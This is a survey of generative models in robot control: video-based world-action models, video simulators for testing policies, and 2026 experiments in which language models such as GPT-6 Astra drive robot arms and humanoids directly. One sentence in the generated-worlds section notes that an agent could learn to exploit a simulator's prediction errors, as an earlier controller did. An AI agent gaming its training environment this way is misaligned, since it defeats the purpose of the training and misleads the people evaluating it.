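| System | Standard tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a VLA | 96.9% | 26.8% |
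| Cosmos Policy, a WAM | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 9.4% |
| Temporal Ratio, designed for this problem | 94.0% | 59.4% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 98.8% | 63.9% |

The two earlier WAMs did worse than π0.5 on the new combinations, even though better generalization is the main argument for starting from a video model.

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that companies optimize video generators for attractive pictures, and they often fail to follow instructions about handling objects. When given 50 pictures of robots with instructions, the original Wan produced a video of the right action 4% of the time, according to an automated judge. After further training on videos whose captions specified the arm, the object and the motion, it did so 90% of the time.

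The other explanation, which Guo and colleagues credit to Mishra and colleagues, is that training on actions can damage what the video model has already learned, much as it made π0 ignore instructions. Guo's team therefore trained the video model first, then kept its original parameters fixed early in action training and adjusted only a small set of added ones. The finished system generates a rough video in a single step and takes about 0.22 seconds per chunk of actions.

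Video Prediction Policy 2 also controlled a real two-armed robot on ten kinds of task, without training specific to them. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for π0.5 and 20.5% for Fast-WAM. All three systems had learned from the same recordings of this type of robot. Since they differ in many other ways, the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from protecting the video model and how much from the captions or the additional video.

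VLAs have also begun to use generated images. NVIDIA's review describes π0.7, a 2026 model from Physical Intelligence, in which a world model generates an image of how the scene should look after the next step and the VLA acts to match it. This helped the robot follow complicated instructions, so the two approaches may merge.

### Generated worlds for training agents

A video model that responds to actions can also serve as a simulator. Genie, Google DeepMind's 2024 model, learned from internet videos with no recorded actions. One part of the model compresses the change between frames into a small code that stands in for the action. Another part predicts the next frame from this code and the earlier frames. Because the code can hold very little, it has to capture the main change, such as a character jumping. A player can then control the generated world by choosing the codes.

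Unlike VPT, which needed some labeled play, Genie needed none. But Genie can't control a robot without a further step that connects its codes to motor commands. Genie 2 and Genie 3 extended the approach to 3D worlds, and Google DeepMind has placed versions of its SIMA game agent in those worlds.

Generated worlds could give agents far more variety than a few hand-built games. The best evidence that agents can learn useful skills in them still comes from systems like Dreamer 4, whose world model learned from recordings of the same game that the agent later played. An agent trained in a more general video model would meet more situations that the model predicts badly, and could learn to exploit the errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did.

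### Testing robot policies in video models

Testing an existing policy is less demanding, because the policy isn't searching for mistakes in the simulator. The policy chooses an action based on a generated image, and the video model then generates the next one. This could save a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenVLA, for which 2,500 trials on real robots took 100 hours of human labor.

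A common measure of such a simulator is the correlation between the success rates it predicts for a set of policies and their real ones:

ρ = Corr(S_real, S_model)

*Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), from the video company Runway, reports a correlation of 0.95 between policies' success rates in the company's own world model and in reality. The announcement doesn't give the number of policies or tasks behind this figure. Predicted success rates can also be wrong even when the correlation is perfect. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality but 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in the model, the correlation is exactly 1. A developer could use such a model to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is reliable enough for a factory.

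Ma and colleagues, from GigaAI and Tsinghua University, studied how well seven video models could test robot policies, though they did not check Runway's result. They joined 324,000 short generated segments into roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete attempts of 20 to 30 segments each, which people then compared with real attempts. A model's ability to keep following the robot's actions over a long attempt mattered more than the realism of its frames. *World-in-World* had reported a similar result for video models used in planning.

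Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest one reason video models can fail at this. They had a model predict the result of a given series of actions, then checked which of 16 real outcomes from the same starting point the prediction most resembled. A model trained only on successful demonstrations matched the right outcome 21.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Training on other actions tried from the same starting points raised this to 71.3%. When used to test policies, a model trained mostly on successes may therefore show a bad policy succeeding.

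### Image and video companies build robot models

By September 2026, companies known for image and video generators were themselves adapting these models for robots. OpenAI also planned to build on its video generator, Sora. These transfers were deliberate, and the companies announced them publicly.

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, released a robot model with open weights on September 22. *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a WAM with 7 billion parameters, built on a model trained on video, images and audio. The company reports a 42.2% success rate on RoboLab, compared with 36.8% for the best earlier open model, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano, and 28.0% for π0.5.

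A faster version of FLUX 3 Action scored 38.3%. According to Black Forest Labs, it needs less computing time than π0.5 per second of robot movement, partly because each prediction covers 2.13 seconds of movement instead of one. If these figures hold on real robots, speed will no longer be a strong reason to prefer VLAs. But RoboLab's tasks are simulated, and DreamZero's results show that a model's rank can change between simulation and real robots.

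Runway announced a WAM, Praxis-1, the same month. Three robotics companies were testing it, and Runway promised to release the weights "in the coming months". The announcement includes videos of robots shelving a book and handling cloth, but no success rates. The main experiment reported compares pretraining on web video with pretraining on video of remotely operated robots. After further training, the average error in placing an object was 16.1 cm with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video. Runway presents this as evidence that ordinary video can replace scarce robot footage. But 16 cm is larger than most cups, so the experiment doesn't show whether web video would be as good for a policy precise enough to be useful.

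## Autumn 2026: a general language model controls robots directly

FLUX 3 Action, Praxis-1 and the other robot policies of 2026 all learned from recordings of robots. SayCan and Code as Policies had used language models that weren't trained on such recordings, but people had to supply the skills or functions that moved the arm. Researchers now use "LLM as policy" for a stricter arrangement, in which a large language model chooses each motion itself, without a lower-level learned policy. In July 2026 this still failed almost every time. In September a new OpenAI model used this way scored higher than 40 specialized policies on a public benchmark.

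### Anthropic's tests in July

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models from Anthropic and other companies control of several simulated robots and one real one. In the main test of direct control, the model operated a simulated arm in kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove. At each step it received camera images and force readings from the gripper, and replied with seven numbers for the gripper's next motion. It did not receive the objects' positions. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many models completed none. Policies trained on LIBERO's standard tasks often succeed more than 95% of the time.

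Legged robots were harder. No model ever got a humanoid with 29 joints to stand up from the floor. The simulator paused while the models computed, so their slowness didn't cause the failures. In real time, the humanoid and a four-legged robot would have needed about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

Berman and colleagues then gave the models extra visual aids. Depth maps and colored outlines of the objects made little difference to their control of the arm, but a movable cursor helped much more. The model could place a small red cross on the gripper camera's image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The model apparently understood many of the tasks but couldn't tell where the gripper was relative to the object.

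The researchers also let the models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. On the standard tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models replaced good actions with worse ones. Mythos Preview did solve some new tasks that MolmoAct could not do by itself.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the launch videos, which showed Astra building 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, led some people to wonder whether it could also control a robot. The following week, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, posted the results of having Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The fifth attempt looked surprisingly good. The Chinese news site 机器之心 collected other early tests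 in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). In one, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a robot with two arms. They allowed no learned policy between the language model and the robot, and did not train the model for the test. Each turn had three steps:

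1. The software sent the model pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the position and angle of both grippers, the joint angles and the number of simulation steps left. The model could reread the text of all earlier turns but saw pictures only from the latest two. It received no depth measurements or object positions.
2. The model replied with a target for one or both grippers, or gave up. A full target for one arm is seven numbers: three for position, three for angle and one for how far the gripper opens. There was no ready-made command for picking something up or putting it down.
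3. Conventional software worked out how to turn the joints to reach the target, moved the arms, and reported how far the gripper had ended up from where the model wanted it.

The model could make at most 100 replies per attempt. With 50 attempts at each task, Zhang and colleagues ran 2,100 trials of Astra and another 2,100 of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. They compared the results with the published scores of 40 robot policies, the best of which was DM0.5:

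| Category | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 8 | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long tasks | 8 | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 6 | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended instructions | 8 | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Average of the categories | 42 | 22.48% | 19.34% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of its trials with the same software. DeepSeek-Flash, another language model, reached 1.92% in a shorter test. The software that moves the arms therefore can't account for Astra's score. But the comparison omits GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released between GPT-5.5 and Astra, so part of the improvement may have come before September.

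Astra's first place depends on the open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. But if tasks were weighted equally instead of categories, Astra's lead would grow to about five percentage points.

Besides the official instruction, the language models were given text from RoboDojo's wiki that the robot policies did not receive, describing each task and how the benchmark scores it. For one pickup task, this text included the requirement that the robot lift the object at least 10 cm. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the policies with the text, and it is hard to say how much it helped Astra. At least some of the policies, however, had the advantage of having trained on demonstrations of RoboDojo's tasks.

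### Good at goals, bad at contact

The results for single tasks are much further apart than the averages:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the 40 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |

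The first three tasks depend on knowing what the result should look like, and small errors in movement do little harm. In the last three, Astra often seemed to choose the right action but failed to carry it out. It picked the right mahjong tile to match the opponent's move, yet never completed the task. When a tube blocked one camera's view of the rack, Astra moved the other arm so that its wrist camera could see the rack. The prompt had recommended using an idle camera this way. While building a tower, it knocked over the blocks already in place when reaching for the next one.

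Astra did outscore the four leading policies at folding clothes, even though the task looks physically difficult. With credit for partial success, Astra scored 76.4 and the best of the four scored 57.5.

Some of the failures may come from how Zhang and colleagues connected the model to the robot. The arm stops after each target and waits for the next one, which makes it hard to catch an object on a conveyor belt or keep a steady pressure on a surface. Without depth measurements, the model also has to estimate distances from ordinary pictures. The results don't show whether the failures come from these limitations or from a lack of knowledge about contact and force.

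In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave Astra more tools and inputs, including a command that checks whether the simulator counts the task as complete and, in some tests, depth maps or touch sensors. Astra then succeeded 26.92% of the time on RoboDojo and 76.0% of the time on RoboTwin 2.0, another two-arm benchmark.

They also built a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, with simple instructions but difficult movements. In their setup, Astra controls an arm by choosing a shift Δp and a rotation Δq. If the gripper starts at position p with orientation q, its target is

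p′ = p + Δp, q′ = Δq ⊗ q

where ⊗ means applying one rotation after another. To pick up a block, the gripper can often keep pointing straight down, so the model mainly has to get Δp right. The tasks in LIBERO-GeoMotion require it to coordinate both and to foresee what the gripper will touch along the way. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts.

In Zhou and colleagues' trials on real robots, Astra succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations. It reliably did basic picking and placing but failed completely at some tasks with tighter constraints.

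Hands with fingers caused even more trouble. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra wrote its own code for grasping a toy with a robot hand. The code failed, even after Astra had summarized its mistakes and a person had given it a hint. The robot succeeded every time with grasping scripts that people had written.

### Sharing control with a learned policy

Astra is good at goals and specialized policies are good at contact, so combining them is an obvious idea. The robotics company Galbot did this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). In its hybrid system, π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps of movement, and Astra either approves up to the first 15 or replaces them with its own short correction.

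Galbot tried both arrangements five times on each of ten RoboDojo tasks. Astra alone succeeded in 26% of the attempts and the hybrid in 48%. According to the published results, π0.5 alone would have succeeded in about 16%. The hybrid took 85.6% of its steps from π0.5, so Astra improved the result a lot by changing a fairly small part of the motion. However, Galbot deliberately chose mostly tasks that π0.5 does badly, so the gain would probably be smaller on tasks that π0.5 can already do.

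The learned policy did not help everywhere. On ten tasks from RoboLab, most of which involve one arm picking up and placing objects, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, the hybrid in 46 and π0.5 in 18. This version of π0.5 had not been trained on these tasks, so the suggestions Astra reviewed in the hybrid were often poor.

Those ten tasks were also easier for Astra than RoboLab as a whole. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports NVIDIA's results on 120 RoboLab tasks. Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it generated the motions directly and 74.8% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Specialized policies reached 51%.

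In July, every model that Anthropic tested had made a robot policy worse at familiar tasks when supervising it. Galbot used a different policy and different tasks, so we can't quantify the improvement since then. But a better language model can clearly change what robots can do by making existing policies more useful, not only by replacing them.

### GPT-6.2 Astra in November

OpenAI's next public Astra model, GPT-6.2, improved on these results within about two months. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on real two-armed robots with the Ember-0 benchmark. Each model attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times, and people check the recordings for missed grasps and collisions. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. With about 480 attempts per model, the difference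 is far too large to be chance.

GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had done either on Ember-0 before, and all 143 earlier valid attempts at the T-shirt had failed. Robot policies usually do badly at tasks with soft objects like these, which change shape as the robot handles them.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test on a simulated humanoid, the same type of robot that no model could get off the floor in July. Each model first practices a task five times and can save notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each time from the saved files. Across ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41.

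GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model tested walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But across 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine.

The results of 0% in July and 61% in November are not directly comparable. Anthropic's humanoid had to get up after a collapse, while Artificial Analysis tests household and factory tasks and lets the models practice first. Saved code also matters, because a model that has written a good program for pressing piano keys can rerun it with a new melody.

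The comparisons on Ember-0 and RoboDojo are better evidence of fast progress because each tested an older and a newer model on the same tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) also reports fast progress, with its index of robot policies rising more than ninefold in three months.

### Delay, cost and damage

Most of the simulated results leave out the model's response time. Galbot measured it in a test where Astra had to guide a humanoid along an obstacle course. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulator was paused during the calls. Even so, the robot did not reach the end of the course in any of five attempts. 机器之心 reports that in another test, Astra had to send 50 commands a second to steer a four-legged robot's walk, and the run lasted only five seconds because the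 model couldn't keep up.

An arm bolted to a table can wait between movements without falling over. The delay makes its tasks take minutes instead of seconds, which may be acceptable in a laboratory but not on an assembly line.

The cost varies widely with the task. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that an early Robocurve test of simple arm tasks cost $0.94 per run with Astra and $2.12 with Claude Fable 5.1. Galbot's RoboDojo tests were much more expensive. Without a learned policy, Astra used 1.132 billion tokens for 50 attempts, or about 23 million per attempt. Each attempt would cost about $226 if all of these were input tokens at OpenAI's standard price of $10 per million. The actual bill depends on how many were repeated text, which OpenAI charges at a separate rate, and how many were output, which costs $50 per million. The hybrid system used a little over half as many tokens.

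Zhang and colleagues had planned to run RoboDojo's official tests on real robots, but they stopped after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept the records of 33 attempts, one of which was a complete success. Because they selected these attempts and stopped early, one in 33 is not a reliable estimate of how often Astra would succeed on real robots in general.

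The software between Astra and the robot rejected targets that the arm couldn't reach, but it didn't guarantee that the arm's path was clear. Zhou and colleagues also report unsafe grasps. Anthropic had a similar problem with a real four-legged robot in July. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a trash can, judged that it was out of the way, then walked the robot into the can and dragged it for a couple of meters. In each case, the model had enough information to detect the danger, but no separate system prevented the movement. Anyone who connects a general model to a robot would need to add such a system.

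### Why did Astra do so much better?

GPT-5.5 did badly with the same software, so the cause must be in the models. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's training data. Outsiders have proposed three explanations, which could all be partly right.

Astra may simply have become better at understanding space. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, does not discuss robots, but it does report large gains on tests that require exact positions:

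| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD, computer-aided design | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, finding items on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| OpenScore String Quartets, reading sheet music | 0.19 | 0.84 |

An agent that uses a computer has to work out the coordinates of its next click from a picture of the screen. Choosing a target for a gripper is similar, with a third dimension and a few angles added. Training a model to use computers might therefore have unintentionally prepared it to control robots. Anthropic's cursor experiment fits this explanation, because the July models needed help locating objects. Anthropic also found that older Claude models did better with a written description of the scene than with the picture, while newer ones did slightly worse. This fits too, because the newer models were getting more out of the pictures.

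Better coding can explain some of Astra's results but not the main one, on the RoboDojo tests, where Astra wrote no programs and chose every target separately. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Astra did write a program, which played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" on a simulated piano with two robot hands. After 33 attempts, it scored 0.902 out of 1, slightly above the 0.886 of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A harder piece by Chopin reached only 0.599 after 150 attempts.

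Another possibility is that Astra uses feedback better. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which Astra could already pick up the object and then interfered with the controls:

| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Pictures upside down | 8 |
| Pictures mirrored left to right | 6 |
| Directions of all three axes reversed | 4 |
| Every movement off by about 10 cm at random | 3 |

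In one attempt with the axes reversed, Astra saw the near edge of the table come into view and concluded that it had confused forward and backward. It corrected this over several more moves and picked up the scissors. Astra had a hint, because the range of permitted coordinates in the description of the controls had also changed. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same test on other models, so the result doesn't show that Astra is better at this than its predecessors. Berman and colleagues compared older and newer Claude models on simple control tasks. Most of the newer models began about as badly as the older ones but improved much more over repeated attempts.

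Examples helped less than feedback. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one successful attempt at the same task in a different scene, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, or to 12.9% when the example was given in words. Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene.

The third explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra on robot data. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) cites a Business Insider investigation of a San Francisco laboratory that OpenAI began building in February 2025. By early 2026, about 100 people were collecting robot data there in three shifts. Neither the article nor anything OpenAI has published shows whether Astra's training included this data.

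Astra's results are weak evidence against a large role for robot data. Policies that learn from demonstrations tend to be best at familiar movements with a lot of contact, such as inserting tubes, and worst at unusual instructions. Astra shows the opposite pattern. Still, a modest number of robot recordings might be enough to teach a model how a gripper's coordinates correspond to what its cameras see, which would help on nearly every task. Claude Fable 5.2's results on the humanoid make it less likely that the explanation is something only OpenAI has, although Anthropic's training data is no more public than OpenAI's.

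If Astra's skill at controlling robots came from learning to use computers and build 3D models, this was a direct transfer. If it came mainly from robot recordings, Astra is closer to RT-2, and the laboratory with 100 employees was a visible sign that this result was coming. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by saying whether Astra's training included robot data. The strict definition of LLM as policy doesn't resolve it, because that definition only rules out training the model for the evaluation.

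### OpenAI changes its plans

Some evidence suggests that Astra's ability surprised OpenAI. The company told Shao that at the start of 2026 its researchers had assumed the best way to make progress in robotics was to build on video models such as Sora. Later that year, the company says, it found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly, and this led it to reorganize.

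By November 13, OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into the main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Those working on hardware and applications joined a larger organization under Greg Brockman, the company's president. Shao's headline uses the word "disbands" for what OpenAI did to the team. The company objected to any suggestion of a retreat and said the change would speed up its robotics work. It still intends to build a humanoid, and CEO Sam Altman hopes to demonstrate it in 2027.

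OpenAI gave this account after the fact, and it fits the company's preferred story that general models will take over specialized work. Its hiring is more independent evidence. 凤凰网科技 reported that OpenAI was still recruiting heavily for robotics in September, with base salaries of up to $500,000 for some positions. 宋 found advertisements still online in November, after the separate team had gone. If OpenAI had long expected a language model to do this work, it would probably have planned its hiring differently.

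Money may also have played a part. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and it had already dropped other projects, including Sora, to free up computing power.

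## How many transfers, how quickly and how unexpected

OpenAI changed its robotics plans after finding that a general model could control robots, which its researchers had not assumed at the start of the year. A count of papers would give thousands of such transfers, most of them variations on a few ideas, so the tally below, compiled for this reference, counts advances in generative modeling instead. It covers 15, from variational autoencoders in 2013 to text-to-video generation in 2022.

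### The tally

The source date is the date of the paper that introduced the advance in the form control researchers later borrowed. The first use in control is the earliest known attempt, even if it failed. A result is competitive if it matched or beat good existing methods on the same control tasks, in simulation or on real robots. The lag runs from the source date to the first competitive result. An advance has lasted if it is still common in control systems in 2026.

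An advance counts as anticipated if some record met the earlier standard before the first success in control. The standard requires a record to name both the kind of generative model and a use in control. "Nearly" means that a record came close to this standard. A dash means that the tally includes no search of earlier records for that advance.

| Advance | Source | First use in control | First competitive result | Lag (years) | Kind of transfer | Lasted? | Anticipated? |
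|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoders | Dec 2013 | 2015 | Mar 2018 | 4.3 | Method | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial networks | Jun 2014 | 2016 | Jun 2016 | 2.0 | Method | Partly | No |
| Normalizing flows | Oct 2014 | 2018 | Apr 2018 | 3.5 | Method | Partly | – |
| Byte-pair encoding | Aug 2015 | 2023 | Sep 2023 | 8.1 | Method | Yes | No |
| Transformers | Jun 2017 | 2018 | Oct 2019 | 2.3 | Method | Yes | Yes |
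| Discrete image tokens | Nov 2017 | 2021 | Jun 2021 | 3.6 | Method | Yes | Yes |
| Text pretraining | Jun 2018 | 2020 | Dec 2021 | 3.5 | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Masked prediction | Oct 2018 | 2020 | Mar 2022 | 3.4 | Weight | Partly | – |
| Energy-based models | Mar 2019 | 2019 | Sep 2021 | 2.5 | Method | No | Yes |
| In-context learning | May 2020 | 2022 | Oct 2022 | 2.4 | Direct | Yes | Nearly |
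| Diffusion | Jun 2020 | 2022 | May 2022 | 1.9 | Method | Yes | Nearly |
| Guidance | May 2021 | 2022 | May 2022 | 1.0 | Method | Partly | – |
| State-space models | Oct 2021 | 2023 | Mar 2023 | 1.4 | Method | Partly | – |
| Flow matching | Oct 2022 | 2023 | Nov 2023 | 1.1 | Method | Yes | – |
| Video generation | Oct 2022 | 2023 | Early 2026 | 3.3 | Weight | Too early | Yes |

Nine of the competitive dates come from systems described under earlier headings:

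| Heading | Systems that set the dates |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020: generative networks in imitation learning and simulated worlds | GAIL (adversarial networks), World Models (variational autoencoders) |
| 2019 to 2022: control treated as sequence prediction | GTrXL (transformers) |
| 2021 to 2026: text predictors as software and game agents | WebGPT (text pretraining), ReAct (in-context learning) |
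| 2022 to 2025: diffusion models in robot control | Implicit Behavioral Cloning (energy-based models), Diffuser (diffusion and guidance) |
| 2023 to 2026: video generators as simulators and robot policies | DreamZero (video generation) |

All 15 advances reached control, and eight are in common use there. The 95% interval for that share is 30% to 75%.

### Six less familiar cases

Byte-pair encoding took the longest to transfer. FAST made it useful for vision-language-action models in 2025, but Yunis and colleagues had already used it in *Subwords as Skills* (2023). They grouped a simulated robot's motions into a fixed set and merged frequent sequences into longer skills, so an agent exploring at random tried whole skills instead of single motions.

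Discrete image tokens come from the VQ-VAE, which *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) introduced. An encoder turns an image patch into a list of numbers x, and the software replaces x with the closest entry in a learned codebook e₁, …, e_K:

k = argmin_i ‖x − e_i‖

The number k is then a token, like a word. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) describes two uses of such codes in control. Ozair and colleagues, whose 2021 work provides the date used in the tally, represented chance events with codes so that a planner could consider several possible outcomes of the same move. Luo and colleagues used each code as one possible action, which reduces a continuous range of motions to a short list. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (2022) searches for plans among such codes.

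A normalizing flow turns noise z into an action a through a function f that can also run backwards, so the exact probability of any action is available:

log p(a) = log p(z) − log |det ∂f/∂z|

If f doubles every number, for example, it spreads the same probability over twice the range, so the density halves. In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues built policies from such functions, with a higher-level policy choosing z for the one below. Urain and colleagues describe a related method. A network first learns from recordings to turn z into plausible motions, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to choose z, so even early attempts resemble sensible behavior. Flows remained a specialist tool, partly because f has to run backwards, which restricts the network's design. Flow matching trains a continuous version without that restriction on its layers. Zheng and colleagues used it for planning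 in *Guided Flows for Generative Modeling and Decision Making* (2023), and it performed about as well as diffusion with a tenth of the computation.

Masked prediction hides part of a text or image and trains a network to fill it in. Xiao and colleagues pretrained an image network this way in 2022, froze it, and trained controllers on its output. VC-1, which was also pretrained this way, did much worse than RT-2 with unfamiliar symbols. A network can learn from masked images what objects look like, but not what people call them, which may be why vision-language models overtook this approach.

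State-space models are an alternative to transformers that carry a summary h of fixed size:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t, y_t = C h_t

A state-space model needs the same amount of computation to process each new observation however long the history is, whereas a transformer needs more as the history grows. In 2023 Lu and colleagues found that a state-space model adapted to reinforcement learning outperformed recurrent networks on tasks that need memory and ran more than five times faster. Handling long histories efficiently matters little for a robot policy that reads only its last two observations, as Diffusion Policy does, so most robotics teams have had no strong reason to switch to state-space models.

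### How long did it take?

The median lag is 2.5 years. If the 15 cases were a random sample, the interval from the fourth-shortest lag to the fourth-longest, 1.9 to 3.5 years, would contain the true median with about 96% confidence. The interval would miss the true median only if at most three of the lags were below it or at most three were above it. Each of these has the same probability as getting at most three heads in 15 coin tosses, which is 1.8%. The cases aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

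Several dates are debatable. Researchers had used masking as an extra training signal in reinforcement learning by 2020, with good results, which would cut the lag for masking to 2.0 years. Reuss (2025), in *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, credits GR-1, a policy first trained to predict video, with strong results at a conference in 2024. Counting GR-1 would cut the lag for video generation to about 1.2 years. With both changes, the median lag falls only to 2.3 years. Reinforcement learning had energy-based policies by 2017, before the image version that the tally dates to 2019, so that case arguably wasn't a transfer. Without it, the median is 2.9 years.

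The lags seem to be getting shorter. Their median is 3.5 years for the nine advances from before 2020 and about 1.7 years for the six since. Part of this drop is an illusion, because an advance from 2022 that will take eight years to reach control can't be counted yet. But part of it is probably real, because control researchers were already using transformers and diffusion by 2022, so a better version of either needed little adaptation. For example, flow matching could replace diffusion in an existing planner.

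In-context learning took 2.4 years to transfer, although direct transfers should have the shortest lags. The language models of 2020 may have been too weak to act as agents, or researchers may have been slow to try them. Once the technique existed, each new model could be used in agents much sooner. Voyager appeared two months after GPT-4, and outsiders were using GPT-6 Astra to control robot arms within weeks of its release. The tally counts methods, so it includes neither of these, although the use of Astra on robot arms was probably the biggest surprise in this history.

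### How many were unexpected?

For two of the ten advances with a verdict, the original paper did not anticipate the transfer to control at all. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proposed five extensions, such as generating images from a given label and learning with few labels, but none involved control. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), which brought byte-pair encoding to language models, discussed future work only on translation. Such transfers soon stop being surprising, though. Six months after GAIL appeared, the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on adversarial networks cited it.

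Diffusion is a borderline case of unexpected transfer. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) said the work might help with representation learning for tasks "from image classification to reinforcement learning". That would mean using diffusion to help an agent interpret what it sees, whereas Janner and colleagues used it to generate the agent's plan. In-context learning is also borderline, because the GPT-3 paper discussed virtual assistants that take goal-directed actions but didn't say how to build one.

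The other six transfers were anticipated, two of them in the source paper. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* ended with an experiment in which the model acted as a small world model, generating views of a 3D maze for a player who kept moving forward or turning right. *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) trained models on the motions of a robotic hand as well as on pictures.

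A forecaster would have found the remaining four anticipations, two-thirds of the total, only outside the source papers. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, named images, audio and video as future uses. Eight months later, *Image Transformer* (2018) added "applications in model-based reinforcement learning". *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) mentioned time series but not control, though Schmidhuber had described controllers with learned world models in 1990. Luketina and colleagues argued in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) that knowledge learned from text could help agents make decisions. Robotics researchers had been planning with predicted video since 2017.

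The share of unexpected transfers depends on what happens to the borderline cases:

| Definition of "unexpected" | Cases | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record fully met the standard | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Stricter: no record even came close | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |

Depending on how the five cases without a verdict turned out, the first share would end up between 27% and 60% of all 15, and the second between 13% and 47%. A stricter test would require a record to name the exact use that later succeeded. *Image Transformer* would then no longer count, because transformers first worked in control as an agent's memory, and the unexpected share would rise to half. A range from a fifth to a half seems a reasonable summary, but ten cases are too few to rule out much higher or lower figures.

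### Why the tally flatters transfers

The most serious problem is that the list was chosen with hindsight. An advance that seemed important in 2016 but led nowhere is unlikely to appear on a list made in 2026. The figure of 15 out of 15 is therefore almost no guide to how likely the next advance is to transfer. A fairer test would start with every prize-winning paper on generative modeling from certain years, chosen without regard to later uses, and track what each one led to.

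Nearly every generative modeling method also gets tried somewhere in control. Reuss found four papers submitted to the same 2026 conference that generated robot actions with discrete diffusion, a recent technique from text generation. Other papers compressed actions with a method from audio software. If enough researchers are looking for ideas, a first use in control is almost guaranteed. Whether the method then outperforms the alternatives and stays in use is more informative.

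Even outperforming other methods is weak evidence when researchers choose which methods to compare against. Reuss writes that the LIBERO benchmark is "basically solved", and that a well-tuned Diffusion Policy can reach competitive scores without internet pretraining, although the versions that papers usually cite score lower. A new method can therefore beat those versions without beating a well-tuned one. Some of the competitive dates in the tally are probably too early for this reason.

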